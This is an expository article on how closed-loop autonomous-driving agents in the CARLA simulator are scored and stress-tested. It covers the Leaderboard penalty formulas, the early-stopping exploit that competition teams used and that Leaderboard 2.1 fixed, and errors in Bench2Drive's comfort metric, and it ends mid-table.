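# How closed-loop driving agents are scored and how their robustness is measured

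## Closed-loop driving tests, agents and perturbations

In a closed-loop driving test, software called the driving agent controls a car, called the ego vehicle, and the agent's actions determine what it sees next. The car is usually simulated but occasionally real. If the agent steers slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from slightly too far left, and the agent has to plan from there. An open-loop test instead uses a recording of a human's drive. The agent receives one moment of the recording and plans a path, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the human took. The recording then continues unaffected by the agent's plan. Open-loop tests are inexpensive to run and need no simulator, but *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that offline prediction error does not necessarily correlate with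 driving quality.

Researchers also use closed-loop tests to measure robustness. They make one change, called a perturbation, and compare the result with a baseline run. The change might be to the camera image, the delay before a command takes effect or the kind of obstacle in the road. How much it worsens the driving depends on where it enters the loop and on which inputs the agent has.

### One cycle of the loop

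Most academic tests run in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator with configurable sensors and weather, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). It runs at 20 steps per simulated second. At each step, the simulator produces sensor data from the ego vehicle's current position, and the benchmark code around the agent, called the harness, adds a navigation signal showing where the route leads. The agent plans, a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and the simulator advances every vehicle by one time step. According to ScenarioRunner's *Setting up your agent for evaluation*, the evaluation code calls the agent's run_step function at every step with a dictionary of sensor readings, and the function returns the control for the ego vehicle.

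The driving agent in *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes one camera image, the car's speed and the next two points of the route. It plans two series of points. One gives the car's intended position every quarter of a second, which sets the speed, and the other gives the intended path metre by metre, which sets the steering angle. Two PID controllers, feedback formulas that react to the gap between wanted and actual values, convert these points into steering and acceleration. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck* that most agents predict a path in this way and leave the steering to a controller, so their closed-loop scores measure the agent and its controller together.

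### How a small steering error grows

In an invented example, an agent drives a car at 10 m/s on a straight road. At the start of every second, it turns the car one degree too far left, and it never corrects the error. In an open-loop test, each plan starts from the human's recorded path, so a plan that is one degree off ends 10 × sin 1°, or about 17 cm, to the side after one second. The test finds the same 17 cm error throughout the drive, so the agent appears to drive very well.

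In a closed-loop test nothing returns the car to the path. The heading error is one degree in the first second, two in the second, three in the third, and the sideways offset after *n* seconds is roughly

$$y_n \approx 0.175 \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \text{ metres.}$$

The resulting sideways drift is 0.52 m after two seconds, 1.05 m after three and 2.6 m after five. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of room on either side, so it crosses the lane line during the third second.

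Unlike the agent in the example, real agents do steer back, and most of them manage it on straight road. But an agent trained by imitation has mostly seen the positions that a competent driver reaches, so a small error can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it errs more. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured this on turns in photorealistic simulators. They checked whether one agent's plan, two seconds ahead, stayed within a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, the plan left the corridor in 2–3% of frames when the agent planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself.

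They also tried the reverse on turns that agents had failed, rotating each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than two degrees, before the controller received it. This rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for one agent, 9 of 19 for another, and 20 of 42 for a group of three. The same rotations with a random sign rescued 0, 2 and 1, respectively. This is good evidence that small heading errors cause many of these failures, though about half remain unexplained.

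*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that planning more often and over a shorter horizon does not necessarily close the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance. Errors can also grow through changes in the traffic situation as well as in the car's position. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes a "snowball effect" in which a tendency that carries no penalty over four seconds makes the car miss a green light, which affects the rest of a route that lasts minutes.

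Open-loop tests have other weaknesses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that they often penalise a plan for differing from the human's even when it is equally safe, and that other road users do not react to the plan. Closed-loop results, however, depend on controller details, the simulator's physics and chance.

Some tests are closed-loop only for the agent's own position. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts tests by where the agent's observations come from and what moves the other vehicles. In its own benchmark, the simulator generates the observations, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so they never brake in response to it.

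### Routes, scenarios, seeds and the expert

A test in the CARLA simulator consists of routes. CARLA's public competition, the Leaderboard, gives each agent a starting point, a destination and a description of the way between them. Many agents receive this description as target points, which are sparse coordinates along the route that can be up to 200 metres apart. A scenario is a staged event on the route, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a construction site blocking the lane or a parked car's door opening.

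Bench2Drive, the most widely used benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one scenario each. The 20 official validation routes in Town13, one of CARLA's maps, average more than 12 kilometres and have around a hundred scenarios each. Agents are usually given a driving score, which is the percentage of the route covered multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and rule violations.

The traffic seed is a number that initialises the random choices in the simulated traffic. In CARLA, using the same seed does not guarantee the same run. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, repeated runs with identical settings and found that they matched exactly until a collision and then diverged.

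Most benchmarks also come with a privileged expert, a driver that reads the simulator's true state instead of recognising things in images. The usual one is PDM-Lite, a set of rules with no learned parts. It searches the map's lane network for a detailed route, bends the route around static obstacles, and brakes if it predicts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of other road users (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025, *LEAD*).

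The expert serves as a reference for what is achievable and produces the demonstrations from which other agents learn, an arrangement researchers call "learning by cheating". TF++, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 all learned from PDM-Lite, and TFv6 learned from a modified version of it. This shared origin affects robustness. PDM-Lite changes lanes around an obstacle in nearly the same way every time, and Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found in *PlanT 2.0* that their agent had more or less memorised the manoeuvre. When they placed the car closer to the obstacle than usual, the agent planned a path that ran into the obstacle.

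### The agents and their inputs

The agents that recur in this literature differ a good deal in how they plan. *HiP-AD* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) predicts path points at several spacings at once. *BridgeDrive* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a typical path from a fixed set and refines it with a diffusion model, the kind of network better known for generating images. For robustness tests, the agents' inputs matter more than their planning methods. LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances as a cloud of points. Many of the short descriptions below come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tested several of these agents side by side.

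| Agent | Main inputs | How it plans | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Six cameras, a discrete command such as "turn left" | One network chains perception, prediction and planning | Gerstenecker and colleagues, *Fail2Drive* |
| VAD | Surround cameras, a discrete command | As UniAD, with the scene reduced to vectors | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues |
| TransFuser++ (TF++) | Front camera, LiDAR, one target point | A transformer network fuses both sensors | Nguyen and colleagues |
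| TFv6 | Wide camera view, LiDAR, radar, three target points | Successor to TF++ | Nguyen and colleagues |
| SimLingo | Front camera, speed, two target points or a verbal command | A small vision-language model | Renz and colleagues |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | Path points at several spacings | Tang and colleagues |
| BridgeDrive | Front camera, LiDAR, target point | Diffusion model on top of TF++'s perception | Liu and colleagues |
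| PlanT 2.0 | True list of objects, drawing of the road layout | A learned planner without sensors | Gerstenecker and colleagues, *PlanT 2.0* |
| PDM-Lite | The simulator's true state | Fixed rules | Nguyen and colleagues |

The TFv6 row gives the model's strongest configuration. Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions without LiDAR or radar, so readers can't tell from the name alone which sensors a tested agent had.

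### Where a perturbation can enter

A tester can perturb six parts of the driving loop: the sensors, the state estimate, the computing time, the instruction, the scene and its traffic, and the vehicle's motion.

Sensor perturbations are the most familiar kind. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied them on a real Volkswagen Passat. Their software intercepts each camera frame or LiDAR scan, adds noise, fog or a blocked region, and passes it to the driving software, which needs no changes. The study covers 41 image and 31 LiDAR perturbations. Some that looked mild on recorded data led to lane departures or collisions once the car drove itself, while others made the offline measurements much worse but barely changed the driving. Image noise cannot affect PlanT 2.0 or PDM-Lite, which have no camera, and LiDAR faults cannot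 affect SimLingo, which has no LiDAR.

The state estimate is the ego vehicle's estimated position, heading and speed. Agents receive target points as coordinates relative to the car, so a one-metre error in the position estimate moves the target point by a metre, even if the camera image is clear. This could matter a lot for agents that depend heavily on the target point. Nguyen and colleagues observed that when the point lay in the adjacent lane, their agent steered aggressively towards it and ignored hazards in between. UniAD and VAD take a command instead of a point, so position errors should affect them less, but Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers their car towards the target point.

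Testers can easily overlook computing time in simulation, because the simulator can wait for the agent to finish each step and there is no delay unless they add one. On a road, a car at 10 m/s travels two metres during a 200-millisecond delay. The perturbation software must also run fast enough for live driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues found the full physical models of snow and fog in LiDAR data too slow for this and replaced them with faster approximations.

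Any driving agent can be given a wrong command, but only agents that read language can be tested with reworded instructions. *ICR-Drive* (2026) reports that rewording a navigation instruction without changing its meaning can alter how such an agent drives, and that misleading instructions do far more harm.

Changes to the scene affect the widest range of agents. For example, the tester can swap a pedestrian for an animal, turn a parked car sideways or block both lanes. The effect of a change still depends on the agent's inputs. An agent with cameras may fail to recognise a stop sign with an altered surface, but in PlanT 2.0's object list the sign is the same box as before. Moving or resizing an object does change the list directly.

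Finally, the tester can move the vehicle. Gao and colleagues tested three agents on turns that the agents normally passed, but rotated the car on the spot by four degrees at the entry to the junction. The agents then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. For each agent, all the failures came from rotations to one side, towards the inside of the turn for two agents and towards the outside for the third. A sideways shift of five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Moving the car does not require altering the agent's inputs, so this kind of perturbation can be applied to any agent.

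### Driving well and losing little

One agent can drive better than another and still lose more of its score when something changes, as the *Fail2Drive* results show. The benchmark uses paired routes with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains an unfamiliar element. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, the share of routes that the agent finishes without a counted infraction. PlanT 2.0 had the best score of the seven learned agents on the familiar routes, 86.4, and fell to 64.8 on the altered ones, a relative drop of 25%. TCP, an older agent with a single front camera, fell by only 9%, from 30.3 to 27.5, but its score on the altered routes was still less than half of PlanT 2.0's.

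One reason is that TCP completed only 39% of the familiar routes successfully, and an agent's score can drop little further on a route it already fails. The other reason is how a strong agent earns its baseline score. When Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a construction site in *PlanT 2.0*'s input, the agent swerved even after they had moved the site to the opposite lane, and it stopped reacting to a site in its own lane once they had removed the cones. It had apparently learned to swerve whenever there were cones. That rule works nearly every time in the standard scenarios, so it raises the baseline score, and the weakness lowers the score only when the scene changes.

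A high baseline does not always mean a large loss, though. SimLingo and TF++ scored almost the same on the familiar routes (80.9 and 80.8), but SimLingo lost 23% and TF++ lost 16.5%. The expert had the highest baseline, 96.3, and the smallest loss, under 2%. However, its developers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its small loss is not evidence that it would handle situations its rules don't cover. A small loss can also mean that the perturbation did not affect the agent's input. For example, fog on a camera lens would not lower PlanT 2.0's score, because PlanT 2.0 does not use camera images.

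## The CARLA driving score and its penalty formulas

Most results from the CARLA simulator, including those of Fail2Drive, build on the Leaderboard's driving score, which has kept its basic form since version 1.0. Version 2.1 changed the penalty formula in March 2025 because many agents scored higher under the old one if they parked partway along the route.

### From one route to the global score

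CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the driving score of route *i* as

$$DS_i = R_i \cdot P_i$$

Here *R* is route completion, the percentage of the route's distance the agent covered. *P* is the infraction penalty, which some papers call the infraction score. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the agent commits infractions, so an agent that completes the route without any infractions scores 100.

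Suppose an agent covers 80% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light. Leaderboard 2.0 multiplies a factor of 0.60 for the collision by 0.70 for the red light, which gives a penalty of 0.42 and a driving score of 33.6. Leaderboard 2.1 instead adds weights of 0.70 and 0.40 and calculates the penalty as 1/(1 + 1.10), or about 0.476, so the same drive scores 38.1.

Once the agent has driven every route, the Leaderboard takes the arithmetic mean of each of the three quantities and ranks agents by the mean driving score. This mean is usually different from the product of the other two means. If an agent finishes one route with a penalty of 0.4 and covers 20% of another without any infraction, it scores 40 and 20, and its global driving score is 30. But its mean route completion is 60 and its mean penalty is 0.7, and their product is 42. The difference is the covariance between the two quantities:

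$$\overline{RP} = \bar{R}\,\bar{P} + \operatorname{cov}(R, P)$$

The covariance tends to be negative because an agent that gets further has more opportunities to commit infractions. The gap between the product of the means and the driving score can be large. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) report a mean route completion of 68.53 and a mean penalty of 0.04 for TF++ on the Town13 validation routes. The product is about 2.7, but the driving score was 0.96.

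### The penalty coefficients

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* use the same formula, in which every infraction multiplies the penalty by a factor *p* that depends on its type. Version 2.1 gives each type a weight *c* instead and divides 1 by 1 plus the weighted count. With *n* for the number of infractions of type *j*, the two formulas are

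$$P_{1.0,\,2.0} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j} \qquad\qquad P_{2.1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor *p* in 1.0 | Factor *p* in 2.0 | Weight *c* in 2.1 | 2.1 penalty after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
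| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly | none | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The last column shows that a single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under either formula. The formulas diverge from the second infraction onwards. Two vehicle collisions leave 0.36 of the score under the old formula and 0.42 under the new one, while eight leave 0.017 and 0.15, respectively.

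Version 2.0 added penalties for scenario timeouts and for driving too slowly. Some scenarios can block the car forever, so the harness releases it after four minutes and applies the timeout penalty. The harness also compares the agent's speed with that of nearby traffic each time the agent completes a quarter of the route, and the penalty for slow driving grows with the difference. Version 1.0 didn't penalize slow driving, and Renz and colleagues note in *SimLingo* that most agents therefore drove very slowly, which makes it much easier to react to other road users.

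Off-road driving has no fixed coefficient. CARLA reduces the infraction penalty, which multiplies the score, by the share driven off-road. This is meant to keep the off-road stretch from adding to the driving score, and it does so exactly if the share is a fraction of the distance driven so far. For example, suppose an agent with no other infractions completes 60% of a route, with the last 10 percentage points off-road. It has driven a sixth of its distance off-road, so its score is 60 × 5/6 = 50, the same as when it left the road.

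### Events that end a route

The Leaderboard stops a route and moves on to the next one if any of the following happens:

- the agent strays more than 30 metres from the route
- the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds
- the simulator and the agent's program lose contact for 60 seconds
- the route takes too long overall
- the agent's code produces an error

None of these events has a penalty coefficient. Route completion stays where it was, and the agent keeps its current score. An agent can therefore end a route at any point by standing still for three minutes.

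Collisions are not on the list, so an agent that hits a car is allowed to drive on and finish, but often it can't. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) found that most of TF++'s scenario timeouts, blockages and off-road stretches on the official training and validation routes followed from a collision. A collision can therefore lower the score twice, through the penalty and through the distance the agent then fails to cover.

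### Why it paid to stop early

Assume that an agent would commit *k* infractions over a full route, spread evenly, and that each one multiplies its score by *p*. After a fraction *r* of the route it has committed *kr* infractions, and under the old formula its score is

$$S(r) = 100 \, r \, p^{kr}$$

The first part grows in proportion to the distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. To find the peak, set the derivative of ln *S* to zero, which gives 1/*r* = *k* ln(1/*p*), and so

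$$r^* = \frac{1}{k \ln(1/p)}, \qquad S(r^*) = \frac{100 \, r^*}{e}$$

For an agent with eight vehicle collisions per route, *k* is 8 and *p* is 0.60. Its score peaks at 9.0 if it stops after 24% of the route. If it drives to the destination, it scores 100 × 0.60⁸, or 1.7. Stopping early therefore makes the score more than five times higher, although the agent drives no better.

Eight collisions on a route is realistic. In the Town13 runs of Koran and colleagues, TF++ drove about 98 kilometres over the 20 routes with 1.65 collisions per kilometre, or about eight per route. On average, it completed only 39% of a route.

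The number of collisions at the peak, *kr\**, equals 1/ln(1/*p*), which does not depend on *k*. For vehicle collisions it is 1.96. Under the even-spacing assumption, an agent that expects more than about two vehicle collisions on the whole route therefore scores best by stopping after about two, and finishing is better only for agents that expect fewer. Real collisions are not evenly spaced, but the flaw remains if they arrive at random and independently (a Poisson process), still averaging eight over the full route. The expected score is then 100·*r*·e^(−*k*(1−*p*)*r*), which peaks at 11.5 points after 31% of the route, compared with 4.1 for finishing.

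### Early stopping in the competition

Zimmerlin and colleagues described this flaw after they had used it themselves in the 2024 CARLA challenge. They worked in kilometres. Their infraction coefficient *I* is the average factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre, so the score after a fraction *x* of a route of *L* kilometres is about

$$DS(x) \approx 100 \, x \, I^{xL}$$

On a 10.3 km route, stopping early raises the driving score of any agent with *I* below 0.907, meaning one that loses more than about 9% of its score per kilometre. The team estimated *I* at 0.43 for TF++, so the best stopping point was 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Because the route length and *I* were both estimates, the team's competition entry set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

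On the Town13 routes, TF++ scored 0.96 when it drove as far as it could and 5.10 when it stopped after one kilometre. Stopping reduced its route completion from 68.5% to 11.5%, but raised its mean penalty factor from 0.04 to 0.43. For a version of TF++ that had not seen Town13 in training, stopping raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73. All these results are means of three evaluations.

The winner of the sensor track used the same trick. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, which is the agent they later renamed SimLingo-BASE, made the car stop after a set distance once its steering was nearly straight, so that it would not come to rest in the middle of a junction where other cars might hit it. They submitted the agent to the official server with four stopping distances:

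| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The 2,100-metre and 2,400-metre versions can't be reliably ranked against each other, because they averaged 5.87 and 5.8 over three submissions each, with standard deviations above 0.8. But the gap between these two and the 1,300-metre version is about as large as the gaps between leading competitors, and it comes from a setting unrelated to driving skill.

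In *SimLingo*, Renz and colleagues list the best official results on Leaderboard 2.0, which all combine a very low route completion with a moderate penalty. Agents may use a detailed road map in the MAP track but not in the SENSORS track. Kyber-E2E and CaRINA build on modular pipelines, which separate perception from planning.

| Agent | Track | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
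|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo-BASE (CarLLaVA) | SENSORS | 18.08 | 0.42 | 6.87 |
| SimLingo-BASE (CarLLaVA) | MAP | 18.89 | 0.36 | 6.25 |
| TF++ | MAP | 11.82 | 0.47 | 5.56 |
| Kyber-E2E | MAP | 15.89 | 0.34 | 5.47 |
| TF++ | SENSORS | 11.34 | 0.48 | 5.18 |
| CaRINA hybrid | SENSORS | 9.56 | 0.31 | 1.23 |

Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from the low route completion that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. The penalties fit this reading. At the theoretical peak the penalty is 1/*e*, or about 0.37, whatever the agent's infraction rate, and the top five entries lie between 0.34 and 0.48. But an agent that gets stuck after a kilometre or two would produce similar numbers, so we can't tell from the table whether a team meant to stop early.

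These are also the latest official results that the recent literature cites. The Leaderboard closed in June 2024, so Renz and colleagues could never submit the full SimLingo model. Koran and colleagues still describe the official test server as inactive in 2026, and give 6.8 out of 100 as the highest score any agent reached on Leaderboard 2.0. New agents now get their scores from local runs, mostly on Bench2Drive or the Town13 routes.

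### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed to replace the infraction penalty with their coefficient *I*, which uses infractions per kilometre instead of the total. They call the result the normalised driving score:

$$\widehat{DS} = R \cdot I, \qquad I = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

where *d* is the distance driven in kilometres. An agent with a constant infraction rate has a constant *I*, so its score grows in proportion to the distance and peaks at the destination. The change also raises everyone's score. To keep the numbers in the old range, they multiplied all the factors by 0.2 when they computed results, so a pedestrian collision has a factor of 0.10 and a vehicle collision 0.12.

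CARLA fixed the problem differently in Leaderboard 2.1, by introducing the weighted sum in the denominator. It explained in the announcement that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but the new formula raises scores overall, so CARLA advises against comparing results from 2.0 and 2.1.

Under the new formula, an agent with *k* evenly spread infractions of weight *c* scores

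$$S(r) = \frac{100 \, r}{1 + ckr}$$

Its derivative, 100/(1 + *ckr*)², is positive everywhere, so driving further always raises the score. The table applies all three rules to the agent with eight vehicle collisions on a 10 km route.

| Rule | Stop at 24% | Stop at 50% | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Normalised driving score | 4.5 | 9.2 | 18.3 |

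The new penalty is the reciprocal of a linear function of the number of infractions, although CARLA calls the penalty itself linear. It drops steeply at first and then flattens. The first vehicle collision takes 41 points off the score of an agent that completes the route, the second takes off 17 and the eighth less than 2. A penalty that fell in a straight line would have kept the flaw, because the score *r*(1 − *ckr*) also peaks partway along the route.

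Because the tail is flat, a poor agent gains little by driving on. In the example, the second half of the route adds only 2 points. At the same infraction rate, the score still falls as the route gets longer, but much more slowly than before.

Stopping early can still raise an agent's score if its infractions come late in the route. The CARLA team wrote that this strategy "will no longer be valid", which is true when infractions are spread roughly evenly. But an agent that completes half a route without an infraction has 50 points, and if it then collides with two vehicles on the way to the destination, it ends with 100/2.4, or 41.7. Stopping early can also raise the normalised score. On a 10 km route, an agent that drives nine kilometres without an infraction and hits a pedestrian in the last one gets 79 points, but would have got 90 by stopping after nine. To exploit this, an agent would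 have to recognise when infractions are likely ahead, which is much harder than stopping after a fixed distance.

The normalised score works badly on short routes. On a 150-metre Bench2Drive route, one vehicle collision is 6.7 collisions per kilometre, which gives a penalty factor of 0.12 to the power of 6.7, less than a millionth. Gerstenecker and colleagues credit the score to Zimmerlin and colleagues. In *PlanT 2.0*, they use it only for the Town13 validation routes and report the ordinary driving score elsewhere. On the Town13 routes, PlanT 2.0 reached a normalised score of 28.6, TF++ 4.94 and the privileged expert PDM-Lite 61.55. PlanT 2.0 completed nearly as much of the routes as the expert (90.6% against 92.35%), so almost all of the difference between their scores comes from infractions.

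### Comparing published scores

Papers use both penalty formulas. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of safety-critical scenarios, adopted the 2.1 formula and its weights within months of the change. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still multiplies the old factors and cites the Leaderboard protocol for them. The choice of formula greatly affects scores on long routes. TF++ scored 1.08 on the Town13 routes under the old formula, without early stopping and without Town13 in its training data. Koran and colleagues tested TF++ on the same routes under the new formula and reported 4.44. The agent covered less of the routes in their runs, so the new formula alone would probably have raised the score by even more. The choice of formula also affects the relative drop in score under a perturbation.

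Route length affects the score even more than the formula does. Zimmerlin and colleagues cut the long Town13 routes into 400 short ones with a single scenario each. Under the old formula, the expert PDM-Lite scored 99 on the short routes and 40.2 on the full ones, though the short version leaves out the minimum-speed penalty. Most of the drop comes from multiplying penalties across scenarios. A full route has about a hundred scenarios, so an agent that keeps 99% of its score in each one ends up with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. PDM-Lite's mean penalty factor on the full routes was 0.44.

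Learned agents' scores fall much further on long routes. TF++ scored about 85 on the short routes. SimLingo-BASE scored 85.94 on Bench2Drive, while the same model scored 6.87 on the official Leaderboard, though Bench2Drive also uses towns that the agent knows from training. A driving score of 85 on short routes therefore means roughly that the agent usually gets through one difficult situation. An agent with that score may still be hardly able to drive ten kilometres without several crashes.

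An advantage of short routes is that agents have no incentive to stop early, as Renz and colleagues point out for Bench2Drive. With one scenario per route, an agent rarely commits enough infractions for the penalty to outweigh the credit for driving farther, and the two penalty formulas give nearly the same score.

### What the score leaves out

The harness registers contacts and rule violations, so near misses do not lower the driving score. An agent that passes ten centimetres from a pedestrian gets the same score as one that leaves two metres. In a robustness test, a perturbation could therefore bring the car much closer to other road users on every route without changing the score, as long as it caused no additional collisions.

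The penalty reflects severity only through the type of infraction. Scraping a parked car at walking pace and hitting an oncoming one at 70 km/h both receive a factor of 0.60, or a weight of 0.70. Gao, Paulissen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, criticised existing metrics for comparing the severity of failures poorly. They built an alternative score, QED, that also covers lane-keeping, weaving and speed, and compared it with human ratings of 30 drivers in six towns. The correlation was 0.96 where good and bad drivers were easy to tell apart and 0.82 where they were not. In the hard cases, QED agreed with the human raters slightly better than they agreed with each other. A score can therefore capture more of what people regard as good driving, although the hard cases suggest that people disagree about how to rank different kinds of bad driving.

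The formula has no term for fault either. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a failure in which TF++ misjudges a turn through dense traffic and hits a vehicle. A pedestrian then walks into the stationary car, and they report this as a second collision. The agent is at fault for the first collision but hardly for the second, even though pedestrian collisions have the highest weight on the list.

The penalty weights determine how much each kind of failure counts relative to the others, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. Under version 2.1, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score as much as running four stop signs. An agent that hits a pedestrian and reaches its destination gets 50 points, more than the 45 given to an agent that drives faultlessly but gets stuck after 45% of the route.

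Weighting infractions differently can reverse a ranking. *DriveMLM* (2023) compared two older agents, ThinkTwice and InterFuser, on long routes in Town05. ThinkTwice had the higher driving score but drove fewer miles per intervention, because it frequently crossed the stop line, an infraction with a small penalty in CARLA. Koran and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of TF++ with an added collision-warning signal. The version they trained from scratch had fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58 against 1.61) and covered more of the routes (46% against 42%), but its driving score was lower (4.88 against 5.07) because it committed more infractions of other kinds.

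## Bench2Drive's success rate, comfort score and default controller

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built Bench2Drive out of short routes because scores on long ones vary so much. An agent that covers 90% of a long route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two. Developers also can't tell from a single score for a hundred scenarios which situations their agent fails in.

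Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 scenario types, with five routes each. An infraction affects only the route where it happens, so running a red light lowers that route's score by 30 points but the mean over all 220 routes by only about 0.14.

### What the benchmark reports

Bench2Drive averages the driving score over all 220 routes. It also reports the success rate, the share of routes on which the agent reaches its destination without a counted infraction.

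Unlike the Leaderboard, Bench2Drive no longer lowers the driving score for slow driving. The maintainers dropped that penalty in August 2024 and doubled the time limit to 4,000 simulation steps, or 200 seconds, according to the project page, Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive*. Most recent papers follow the new rules, but some results still include the penalty. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* notes that the same agent scores systematically higher under the new rules. The scoring script also counts any missing route as zero, so a simulator crash that loses one route can lower an agent's score by up to 0.45 points.

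Five ability scores give the success rate for groups of scenarios that require merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way or obeying traffic signs. Each group contains only part of the 220 routes, so a few routes can move an ability score by several points. The maintainers corrected an error in these scores in October 2024, so earlier ability results are unreliable.

Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. A value of 200 means the car drove twice as fast as that traffic. Comfort is the share of one-second segments in which the car's acceleration and turning stay within limits from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded human driving.

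### Equal driving scores, different success rates

Suppose two agents drive ten routes each. The first reaches every destination but hits one car on each route, so it scores 60 every time. The second drives six routes perfectly and gets stuck at the start of the other four. Both have a driving score of 60, but the first has a success rate of 0% and the second 60%.

Real agents show smaller versions of this difference. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares planners that receive the simulator's true state with sensor-based agents on the same routes. Among the sensor-based agents, WoTE has a slightly higher driving score than DriveTransformer (61.71 against 60.20) but succeeded on only 69 routes, compared with DriveTransformer's 79. PLUTO, a true-state planner, also succeeded on 79 routes, but its driving score is 4.5 points higher than DriveTransformer's, so it got more partial credit on the routes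 it failed.

The success rate is stricter than the driving score but cruder. An agent that scrapes a parked car just before its destination fails the route, as does one that runs over a pedestrian at the start. The choice of metric also affects the results of robustness tests. If a perturbation adds one vehicle collision to every route of a perfect agent, the driving score falls by 40% and the success rate by 100%.

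### How the comfort score came to reward standing still

In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran eight agents on all 220 routes and found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long the car stood still. The correlation between comfort and time stationary was 0.97. For six of the eight agents, the comfort score was within 2.5 points of the percentage of time the car was stationary.

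The code contains several errors:

- nuPlan's limits assume ten measurements per second. CARLA logs 20, but the code still calculates rates of change as if there were ten.
- The code smooths the measurements over 0.35 seconds, while nuPlan uses 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The shorter window lets through noise that a passenger would not feel.
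- CARLA gives turning rates in degrees, but the limits are in radians, which makes them about 57 times too strict. nuPlan allows a car to turn at 0.95 radians per second, or about 54 degrees. Bench2Drive's code fails a car that turns by more than about one degree per second.
- In place of yaw acceleration, which is the change in the turning rate, the code uses the turning rate itself.
- The code smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends.

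Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write that the first error doubles the calculated jerk, but their description suggests that it halves it, because the code divides by a time step twice as long as the real one. The other errors are still more than large enough to make ordinary driving fail, and the code rated almost every segment with a moving car as uncomfortable.

Correcting the code is not enough, because a stationary car meets every limit and adds another comfortable segment each second. Suppose one agent finishes a route in 20 seconds, five of them comfortable, and scores 25% for comfort. Another drives for ten seconds, two of them comfortable, then stands still for 90 and scores 92%.

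Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore divided each route into 100 equal sections of about one to two metres. A section counts as comfortable only if the car stays within the limits throughout it, so standing still adds nothing to the score. They also pooled the sections from all routes, so that a route on which the car gets stuck early no longer counts as much as a completed one. The comfort score's correlation with stationary time fell from 0.97 to 0.66 after the code corrections and to 0.06 with the distance-based sections. The number of sections changes the scores considerably, but the agents ranked in the same order with 10, 20, 50 and 100 sections.

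Three of the eight agents are new here. Orion combines a language model with a generative planner, SparseDriveV2 picks the best path from a fixed set, and CaRL is a privileged agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Comfort with corrected code | Comfort by distance | Efficiency | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
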